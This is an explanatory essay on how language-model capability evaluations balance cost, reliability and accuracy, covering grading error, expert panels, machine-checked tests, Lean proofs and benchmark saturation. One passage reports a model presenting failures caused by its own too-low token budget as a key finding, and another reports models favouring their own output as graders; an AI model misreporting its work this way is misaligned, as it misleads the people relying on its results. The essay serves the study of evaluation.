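# Cost, reliability and accuracy in evaluations of language-model capability

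## What cost, reliability and accuracy mean, and why they pull apart

A capability evaluation tests what a language model can do. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, agents, which use tools such as a browser or a terminal to do long jobs. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new model improves on the last one, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Evaluators want a result that costs little to get, stays the same when the test is repeated, and is correct.

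Making an evaluation cheap, reliable and accurate at once is hard, largely because of grading. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert graders as the gold standard for quality, but expensive and slow. Software that searches for particular strings of text costs far less, but it often misses meaning and can fail when the formatting changes.

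### One evaluation, from task to score

Suppose a law firm wants to know how well a model reviews commercial leases. A lawyer writes a set of tasks, each with a lease and an instruction to list the clauses that put the tenant at risk. A single attempt by the model at a task is called a run, and it produces an output, here a short memo. A grader reads the memo and marks it pass or fail, perhaps against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good memo must contain. The firm does this for every task, and the score is the share of memos that pass.

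The lawyer charges for writing the tasks, the model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, and the grader charges for reading the memos. Cost also includes delay, because a grade that takes three weeks may arrive after the firm has had to decide.

Error comes in at the same places. A different set of equally suitable leases would have given a somewhat different score, and so would a second run on the same leases, because a model picks its words partly at random. A tired grader may fail a memo they would have passed when fresh. These errors are random and tend to cancel over many tasks. Other errors don't cancel. If the grader favors long memos, every long memo benefits, and if the lawyer chose only tidy leases from the firm's own templates, the score will be too high however many the model reads.

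Ordinary software can grade in place of a lawyer if the firm asks only questions with a fixed answer, such as the date the lease ends. Another language model can grade the memos if its instructions include the rubric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published, reusable evaluations) from conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching with an answer key, 17% on a model grader and 13% on human ratings.

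Cheap automatic grading of free text predates today's models. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a score for machine translation. It measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in human translations, with a penalty for translations that are too short. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summaries, mostly does the reverse, measuring how much of the human text appears in the machine's. Both cost next to nothing and always give the same text the same score. But because they count matching words, they can miss a change in meaning. The output "the patient should take aspirin" contains five of the six words in the reference text "the patient should not take aspirin" but gives the opposite advice.

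### Consistent scores and true ones

Cost is the money, expert time, computing and delay involved in writing the tasks, running the model and grading the output. Reliability is how little the score changes when someone repeats the evaluation with new runs, graders or a new sample of tasks. Accuracy is how close the score is to the model's true capability. A score can be reliable without being accurate because of bias, which is error in the same direction each time.

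Educational testing has a long-standing theory of how reliability differs from accuracy. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. In the classical theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over endless replications, regardless of what they actually know, and measurement error is the difference between an observed score and that average. A bias shifts the average itself, so it can lower a test's validity without affecting its reliability, as Lee and Harris note. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. It is a broader idea than accuracy because it depends on what people use the score for, but bias harms both.

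Christodoulou and Wheadon note in *The black box of AI assessment* that any two markers will agree on a ten-word spelling test, but the result is weak evidence of how well a child writes. They work for No More Marking, which sells AI marking, and they concede that an AI marker could in an extreme case be measuring essay length, which is highly reproducible. The usual statistics would not reveal this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, points out that when every model grader in a study rewards an irrelevant property such as length, the candidates' scores spread further apart in a consistent way, which raises the coefficient that is supposed to measure reliability.

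Some graders are consistent but biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as graders by having them choose the better of two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Both also favoured answers based on the order in which they were presented, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

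Reliability can also describe a model rather than a measurement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm when it fails. Two models could both score 50%, one by passing the same half of the tasks every time and the other by passing each task on half of its attempts. The paper measures consistency of outcome as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that pass, so the first model gets 1 and the second gets 0. An evaluation can measure either model's average score precisely, so a measurement can be reliable even when the model is not. Telling the two models apart, however, takes more than one run per task.

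### The size of the error

For n tasks, k runs per task and r grades per run, the expected squared error of the average score is:

squared error = bias² + T/n + R/(nk) + G/(nkr)

T, R and G are variances, that is, average squared distances from a mean. T is the task variance: how much the model's underlying pass rate differs from one task to another. R, the run variance, captures how much results differ between runs on the same task, and G, the grading variance, how much grades of the same output differ. The square root of the last three terms together is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. The matching cost is:

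cost = n × task price + nk × run price + nkr × grade price

The task and run terms follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. For pass-or-fail grades with one run per task, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the variances separately. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this to HumanEval, a 164-question coding benchmark. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 4 points, and two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

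Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Whether T belongs in the sum depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Someone interested only in the fixed set can drop T/n. Most people who quote a benchmark score are making a claim about the wider universe, so T/n stays in.

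Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes T equal to 1/12 and R equal to 1/6. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Extra runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because T/n remains. If tasks cost nothing, adding new ones is better than repeating old ones, because a new task shrinks every chance term. When tasks are expensive, the best number of runs per task is roughly √[(R/T) × (task price ÷ price of a graded run)]. If a task costs $200 to write and a graded run costs $55, that comes to about three runs in Miller's case.

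The largest source of variance differs between benchmarks. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where a panel of three models grades the outputs, collecting fresh responses contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as grading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the reverse on a safety benchmark, where terms involving the choice of model grader made up 73% of the variance. Using three graders and three prompt wordings there instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would gain only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam graded with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. A small pilot to find the largest source costs little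 compared with spending the whole budget on reducing the wrong one.

### The error that more data leaves alone

Three of the four terms are each divided by a count, so an evaluator can shrink them by paying to increase the counts. Bias isn't divided by a count, so spending more on the same method narrows the error bar without reducing the bias. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contain the right value less often as the number of items grows, because they leave out the error from the choice of grader and prompt.

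Changing the method can reduce some of this error. Messing treats each grader's peculiarities as a source of variance, which shrinks when the evaluator averages over several graders. With a single grader, they affect the score exactly as a bias would. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with 350,000 judgments by nine model graders and isolated the error that comes from a particular grader favoring a particular system. Adding questions does not reduce that error. A standard reliability coefficient measures the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems, and its conventional threshold is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, a single grader from among six current models could not reach 0.8 with any number of questions, and reaching it took five graders. Anand found this limit when graders gave points on a rubric, but it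 almost disappeared when they chose the better of two answers. Averaging over several graders does not reduce faults they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

Making an evaluation more reliable can also make it less accurate. Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, just to make scores repeatable. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across a set of true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one third and certainty. At its normal temperature, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it scores 75% on every run, which is eight points too high as a measure of the model at its normal temperature.

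Bias comes from the tasks as well as the grading. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The rest depend on an argument that success on exam questions or artificial puzzles carries over to real work. If that argument is weak, the results can be biased even when the grading is perfect.

### What $10,000 can measure

Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 and a large stock of tasks already written. Each run costs $5, each grade from an expert costs $50, and each grade from a model costs $0.10. These prices are illustrative, but the gap between the two grading prices is not exaggerated. Dev and colleagues found that model graders were more than a thousand times cheaper than human graders who weren't experts. Each output passes or fails, the true pass rate is near 50%, and each task is run and graded once. Assume for now that the experts are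 always right.

An output graded by an expert costs $55, so the evaluator can afford 181 of them, and the standard error is √(0.25/181), or 3.7 points. An output graded by a model costs $5.10, so the evaluator can afford 1,960, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points. But if the model grader is too lenient and raises the pass rate by 6 points, the total error is √(6² + 1.1²), or 6.1 points.

| | Expert grades | Model grades |
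|---|---|---|
| Cost per graded output | $55.00 | $5.10 |
| Outputs for $10,000 | 181 | 1,960 |
| Standard error | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Bias | 0 (assumed) | 6 points |
| Total error | 3.7 points | 6.1 points |

The model grader's score is more reliable but less accurate. A model with a true pass rate of 50% would score about 56%, with a 95% interval of about two points on either side, so the true rate would lie well outside the interval.

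The two methods break even when the model grader's bias is about 3.5 points, but that threshold depends on the budget. Setting the two total errors equal gives bias² = 0.25 × ($50 − $0.10)/budget, because the price of a run cancels out. With $40,000, experts do better once the model grader's bias exceeds 1.8 points. With $2,500, the threshold rises to 7.1 points, and the lenient grader does better than the experts. Large evaluations therefore need a less biased grader than small ones, which is awkward because people most want to save on experts when an evaluation is large.

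*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the standard formulas for error bars are inadequate below a few hundred data points, and 181 is in that range. The formula used here holds up fairly well near a pass rate of 50%, but it would not for a model that passes 3% of the time. If the grader is equally lenient towards two models, the 6 points cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, so leniency biases the comparison only if it favours one model. An evaluator comparing two models can therefore tolerate more grader bias than one deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

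Evaluators have four main answers to the problem. Paying experts to grade keeps bias low but limits the sample size, and its success depends on whether the experts agree with one another. Testing only what a machine can check makes grading almost free and perfectly repeatable, but high scores on such tasks may not reflect real ability. Letting models grade extends cheap grading to open-ended work, but a model may not catch the mistakes of another that is equally good or better. Evaluators can also use a few expert grades to estimate and remove the bias in many automated ones, a method called prediction-powered inference. This saves money only on grading, so it helps least when each task is a long and expensive agent run.

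## The case for paying experts to grade

For much paid work, such as an architect's drawings or a short animation, a client can tell whether the result is acceptable but could not have listed every requirement beforehand. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects of this kind. According to Scale AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 domains, for which the original freelancers earned $143,991, or about $600 a project. Software could confirm that a 3D file opens but not that a client would accept it, so human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional produced. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A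 Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, wants people to do more of the grading. In its podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the benchmark developer Tom Adamczewski says human grading would once have been ludicrous, because benchmarks had a thousand or so items and human time was too expensive. Some benchmarks are now far smaller, and a demonstration may have a single output that costs tens of thousands of dollars to produce. He gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which Anthropic's Claude wrote using up to about $20,000 of computing. Having three engineers inspect it for eight hours each at $100 an hour would cost $2,400, which adds only 12% to a $20,000 bill.

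Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, likes both machine checking and human judging, but doubts "fuzzy qualitative AI judgment". He would use the judging systems that already exist for human work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two judges mark every proof against a detailed rubric, revise it when unforeseen approaches turn up, and argue over the marks. Google had its AI's proofs submitted anonymously, so they went through the same process as the students'. Burnham and Adamczewski suggest doing the same with short-story contests and academic peer review, although Burnham admits that some fields are already short of referees.

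An important reason to pay experts is that they can revise the rubric as they grade. A rubric written in advance is a guess about how the outputs might go wrong, so a grader who only applies it will miss any fault its writer didn't foresee. An expert may notice the fault anyway and add it to the rubric.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he argues that subjective grading of real work is underrated, especially as the usual benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks. AI safety researchers already use subjective grading when they attack a model to find its weaknesses and then rate how dangerous it is.

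Epoch expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt per task and no human help.

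The rubrics in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) list what Epoch expects of an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The items the models met may also be the easier ones, so the score may overstate how close they are to automating the work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

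In one of those experiments, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that an expert can catch. It ran a pilot study of other models and set their token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one run, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker that recomputed the percentage could find it correct, and the finding might pass a rubric item that requires clear results backed by data. But someone who has run such experiments would ask why so many answers were blank. Once a person has found the mistake, a new rubric item can cover it and a cheaper grader can look for it, though the next model may make a different mistake.

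The graphic design task needed a different kind of judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, although open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even there. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. So a model can sometimes meet the employee standard.

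In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about letting them grade.

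The rubrics separated the six models, all of which would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. They also separated Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra, which conventional tests could not do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it. The reverse happened in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166 but the two were level on Epoch's own work.

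Advocates of expert grading can take this as evidence that real work draws on abilities the benchmarks miss, but the sample is small. With 11 tasks, as in October, a 17-point gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if the gap's standard deviation across tasks is below about 25 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation if Fable 5.2 led by a similar margin on nearly every task, but a different 11 tasks might have erased the lead if most of it came from two or three. Tasks in the same area also resemble one another, which weakens the evidence further.

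The results are also about one employer. Epoch sets the standard for its own jobs, and another organisation might accept a busier chart or insist on a better experiment. The researchers conclude that models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch". That claim is narrow, but because the tasks are Epoch's actual work, the researchers don't have to show that exam questions resemble a job.

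### What an expert panel costs

Even a small expert-graded benchmark takes a lot of labour. BioTAQ has 48 open-ended questions on sensitive laboratory biology, and doctoral-level biologists wrote a separate scoring guide for each, with between 1 and 22 criteria. Dev and colleagues report that three doctoral-level biologists then graded each answer, and the average of their grades became the reference score. Grading one answer per question from a single model, Mistral-7B, therefore took 144 expert grades. A score based on 48 answers is still imprecise. If the graders marked each answer pass or fail, the standard error at a pass rate of 50% would be about 7 percentage points.

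Finding graders is the first expense. Few people have a doctorate in the relevant field of biology, and fewer still can be trusted with material that might help someone cause harm. Some studies must then train their graders. Dev and colleagues had non-expert essay graders complete a training module because the original expert graders had done so, but BioTAQ's graders had no training.

The time needed to read and grade an answer varies widely. Non-experts, with at most introductory college biology, took about four hours to grade all 48 BioTAQ answers, or about five minutes each. An expert might be faster because the terms are familiar, or slower because they may find more to check. A research report or an agent's log can take far longer to grade than a short answer. In a second biology benchmark, an agent tries to order DNA online, and its logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words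 or parts of words). Only one of three experts graded each log.

Suppose experts charge $100 an hour, writing a task and its rubric takes two hours, and each of three graders needs four hours of training. The $50 per grade assumed earlier would buy half an hour of reading at this rate. The table compares answers that take five minutes to grade with reports that take an hour.

| Cost for 48 tasks and three graders | Short answers | Long reports |
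|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and rubrics | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Training graders | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Grading one model's outputs | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| Total for the first model | $12,000 | $25,200 |
| Each further model | $1,200 | $14,400 |

For short answers, most of the money goes to writing the tasks, and testing another model is fairly cheap even with three experts grading. For long reports, grading is the largest expense and must be paid for again with every model. Testing six models would cost $18,000 with short answers and $97,200 with long reports, excluding recruitment and the cost of running the models.

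Three graders per output are often more than the statistics justify. With one run per task, the error and cost formulas in the previous section put the best number of graders at roughly √[(G/(T + R)) × (price of a task and its run ÷ price of a grade)]. Suppose the grading variance G is a quarter of the combined task and run variance, T + R, and a grade costs $50. If a task and its run cost $5, one grader is enough, and the rest of the money is better spent on more outputs. If they cost $1,000, the best number is about two. An evaluator may still want more than one grade on some outputs, since a single grade doesn't show how much experts disagree.

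Grading may also get slower as models improve. Burnham says failures on the Remote Labor Index have been so bad that evaluators could judge most deliverables by their general appearance. In one test, an agent asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob. He expects finer judgments to be harder, since a grader who can reject a blob in seconds has to check a nearly correct engineering drawing closely.

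Expert grading takes time as well as money. Six models attempting 11 tasks produce 66 outputs. If two graders each spend an hour on every output, the grading takes 132 hours, more than three working weeks for one person. More graders would finish sooner, but someone has to recruit and train them. Meanwhile, the models change. *Our latest work* shows that Epoch AI published its October results by 23 October and its next report on 17 November. By then, both of the models that led in October had successors.

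Burnham acknowledges that evaluators who rely on human grading can't quickly test an interesting new model from a little-known company, and that scores will arrive more slowly, but he considers these drawbacks acceptable. He suggests running small tests of tasks AI clearly can't do yet, perhaps every four months, so that evaluators have a baseline and a practised method ready when capabilities jump. This approach suits someone following the general direction of AI better than a developer who must choose between two versions of a model this week.

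### When the panel has gone home

An expert-graded study is harder to repeat than a machine-checked test, which anyone with the software and the answer key can rerun years later. Part of the expert standard depends on how the graders interpret the rubric. A rubric may call for a "clear explanation", but the graders have to decide how clear, often by discussing the first few outputs. Unless someone writes these decisions down, they are lost when the study ends.

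If a new panel is five points stricter than the old one, a new model that is five points better than its predecessor will get the same score. Strictness largely cancels when the same panel grades both models, but it biases comparisons between studies. More grading won't remove that bias, and nobody can tell how large it is from the two scores alone.

The usual remedy is to have the new panel regrade some of the old outputs, mixed in with the new ones so that the graders can't tell which are which. The average difference between the old and new grades is an estimate of the change in strictness. But this means paying for more grades, and the estimate has its own error. If the differences between the two panels' grades for the same output have a standard deviation of 15 points, regrading 20 outputs gives an estimate with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Grading more new outputs doesn't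 reduce that error. The method also works only if somebody kept the old outputs, including any files and charts.

A standing team has an advantage here. Epoch's employees use their standard every day, and Epoch could run a second round within weeks without assembling an outside panel. But staff change, and so does an organisation's idea of good work, perhaps because its own tools have improved. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a single round, so it is safer to interpret than a difference between the October and November scores, which could also reflect changes in the tasks or in the graders' strictness.

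Outsiders often can't repeat an expert study. BioTAQ's owners have not published its questions and scoring guides because the biology could be misused, so another laboratory couldn't check the grades even if it had three qualified biologists.

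## The case for testing only what a machine can check

A machine-checked test can be regraded without reassembling a panel of graders. *GameEngineBench* (2026) uses hidden tests to check whether coding agents completed tasks in a networked game engine. Eleven configurations attempted 110 tasks each, and when the researchers regraded all 1,210 submissions, every verdict matched the original.

Checking by machine reduces the grading variance in the error formula to zero and makes grading almost free. An evaluator with $10,000 could grade 2,000 outputs at $5 per run, for a standard error of 1.1 points. That matches the precision of the cheap model grader in the earlier example, without its 6 points of leniency.

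Repeatable grading also makes a change in the score easier to interpret. *GroundEval* (2026), a framework that scores agents from a log of their actions, always gives the same log the same score under the same rules. If a new version of a model scores lower, the grader can't have caused the drop, though chance differences between runs might have.

An automatic grader doesn't have to be as capable as the model it grades. A short program can confirm that two large primes multiply to a given 200-digit number, even if it could never have found them. Experts struggle to grade work they can't follow, so this advantage matters more as models improve.

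### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares an answer with a key. Suppose the question is when a lease ends, and the key is 31 March 2028. The software finds the answer in the output, usually on a line specified in the prompt. It converts the date to a standard format, so that "March 31, 2028" also counts, and looks for a match. Multiple-choice questions avoid the formatting problem but let a model score points by guessing. With four options, a model that can correctly answer half the questions and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average. Subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75 recovers the 50%, but makes the standard error a third larger.

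Tests can check a program by running it. If the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, one test might require that 3, 1, 2 gives 2, and another that 4, 1, 3, 2 gives 2.5. Code that doesn't average the two middle numbers of an even-length list will fail the second test. The evaluator hides the tests so that the model can't write code that just returns the expected values. *GameEngineBench* counts crashes and timeouts as failures. Its tests check for the required behaviour, not similarity to the researchers' own solution, so a different but correct program can pass.

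For agents, the software can inspect the state of a computer system after the work is done. Suppose an agent has to move a client meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and tell the attendees. The evaluator sets up a simulated calendar and mailbox and, after the agent finishes, checks that the meeting is on Thursday, that Tuesday's slot is empty and that every attendee has a message with the new time. The software should also check that nothing else has changed, because otherwise an agent could pass after deleting the rest of the week's appointments. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes AutomationBench, a benchmark of simulated business applications that checks for forbidden changes and gives no partial credit.

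Formal proof checking applies the same idea to mathematics. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes them as 2m and 2n and adds them to get 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, both the statement and the steps are code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Lean helps with the problem that no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck".

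### Paying experts once

Experts still have to write the tasks, and a task that a machine can grade takes longer to write because someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct and try the check on good and bad outputs. *GameEngineBench* revised its tests and instructions after studying failures in preliminary runs, then froze the tests and reran every configuration on all the tasks.

Each task in the 48-task benchmark from the previous section took two hours to write, at $100 an hour. If a machine-checked task takes ten hours, writing the set costs $48,000 instead of $9,600, but there are no graders to train or pay. The table compares total costs, leaving out the cost of running the models.

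| Models tested | Experts grade short answers | Experts grade long reports | Machine grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $25,200 | $48,000 |
| 3 | $14,400 | $54,000 | $48,000 |
| 10 | $22,800 | $154,800 | $48,000 |
| 40 | $58,800 | $586,800 | $48,000 |

Machine checking becomes cheaper than grading long reports when the evaluator tests a third model, but it takes more than 31 models to become cheaper than grading short answers. The comparison assumes that the evaluator can turn the task into something a machine can check, which is hardest for long reports.

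### Grading a proof

Proof checking comes closest to being cheap, reliable and accurate at once. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *Understanding AI* (November 2026). A person reading one line a second, 2,000 hours a year, would need more than two years to read the proof's 17 million lines of Lean.

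Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and that nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's own kernel, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

A day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and it could have another, so two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

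Such a check does cost something. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the job needed a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That still costs far less than two years of an expert's time.

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its writer intended, so people still have to. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In that version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a benchmark, this slip would make the task impossible, and every model would fail it. A different slip could make the task trivial, and the checker would then accept a valid proof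 of the wrong statement.

The proof can also be of a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. But of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an evaluator who counted every file that compiled as a solved problem would give unearned credit for about 13% of these theorems.

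Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Other statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern. A benchmark can limit this work by fixing its statements in advance, so that an expert reads each one once and every later model has to prove exactly that statement.

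Even with perfect grading, a famous proof is only one result on one task. Measuring how good a model is at mathematics requires a sample of problems and a count of the failures. And outside mathematics and some kinds of software, people rarely have a formal statement of what they want.

### From proofs to professional work

Agents' Last Exam tries to extend automatic scoring to professional work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 250 industry experts, who contributed projects they had already completed. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from mould-flow simulation to legal fees. For each task, an expert supplies the instructions, the input files, the expected result and the criteria for judging it. Engineers turn the criteria into code and test the task. A committee of experts then checks that the expected result is right and that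 the limits are neither too tight nor too loose.

Most tasks use a pass-fail check followed by a score. For example, if an agent has to produce a path for a cutting machine, the software first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, the software measures how closely the finished surface would match the reference. The agent can choose any path that meets the conditions, so the grading doesn't depend on a single right answer.

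According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk about the benchmark, the researchers send a task back for redesign if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. For example, they changed a request to design an original role-playing game into a task of reproducing an existing game in a new engine, so that software could compare the two games frame by frame. For a minority of tasks, such as video clips, a model still judges the output, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and ordinary code adds up the answers.

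Redesigning a task makes the grading reliable but can change the job being tested. Reproducing a game takes programming skill and patience, but designing one also takes imagination, which the new task doesn't test. Checks can also miss parts of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that scoring may confirm only that a script runs, or that a figure is correct, without examining the records behind it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that experts write the criteria for acceptable work as well as the tasks, because almost no existing suite checks whether the profession would accept the result. Agents' Last Exam involves experts in this way, which is probably its best defence against the objection.

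In the June results, no agent fully passed more than one of the 38 hardest public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has since passed six of them (15.8%), according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. It passed 38.2% of the whole public set, which cost an estimated $1,340 to run. If experts charging $100 an hour had spent an hour grading each of the roughly 150 results, they would have added about $15,000. Automatic scoring therefore removes most of the cost of this kind of evaluation, but not the cost of running the agent.

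### Tests that wear out

The tasks themselves don't stay useful. A test leaks when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then remember an answer instead of working it out, so its score may be too high. A test saturates when the best models all score about the same, close to the highest score any model has reached. The scores may still be correct, but they no longer help anyone choose between the leading models.

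*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise, and 0.7 or more counts as high. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, the index is 0.86.

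That figure depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so 400 questions count as 20. If all 400 counted, the index would be only 0.05. Changing this choice has little effect on how benchmarks rank by saturation, but fewer than one in five stay in the same category, so the count of 29 is rough. The study's finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

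Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Private tests did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to draw a conclusion. Keeping a test private can prevent leakage, but models can still get better at the task. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of answers, so saturation isn't limited to machine-checked tests.

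Benchmarks can need frequent replacement. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, launched version 4 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company had held back changes to keep the index stable through major model launches, but decided that models were improving fast enough to call for an interim update.

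Version 5 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three more tests, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions, and removed saturated and public questions from its own knowledge test. Private test sets or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its guide to the method, lists nine current evaluations and 14 retired ones, several of them older versions of tests still in use. Four of the nine, which carry 40% of the weight, are scored by program tests, checks of completed work, or a server that marks numerical and symbolic answers. Most of the rest involve rubrics or a model grader. Even a company that has to test dozens of models therefore doesn't limit itself to what ordinary software can check.

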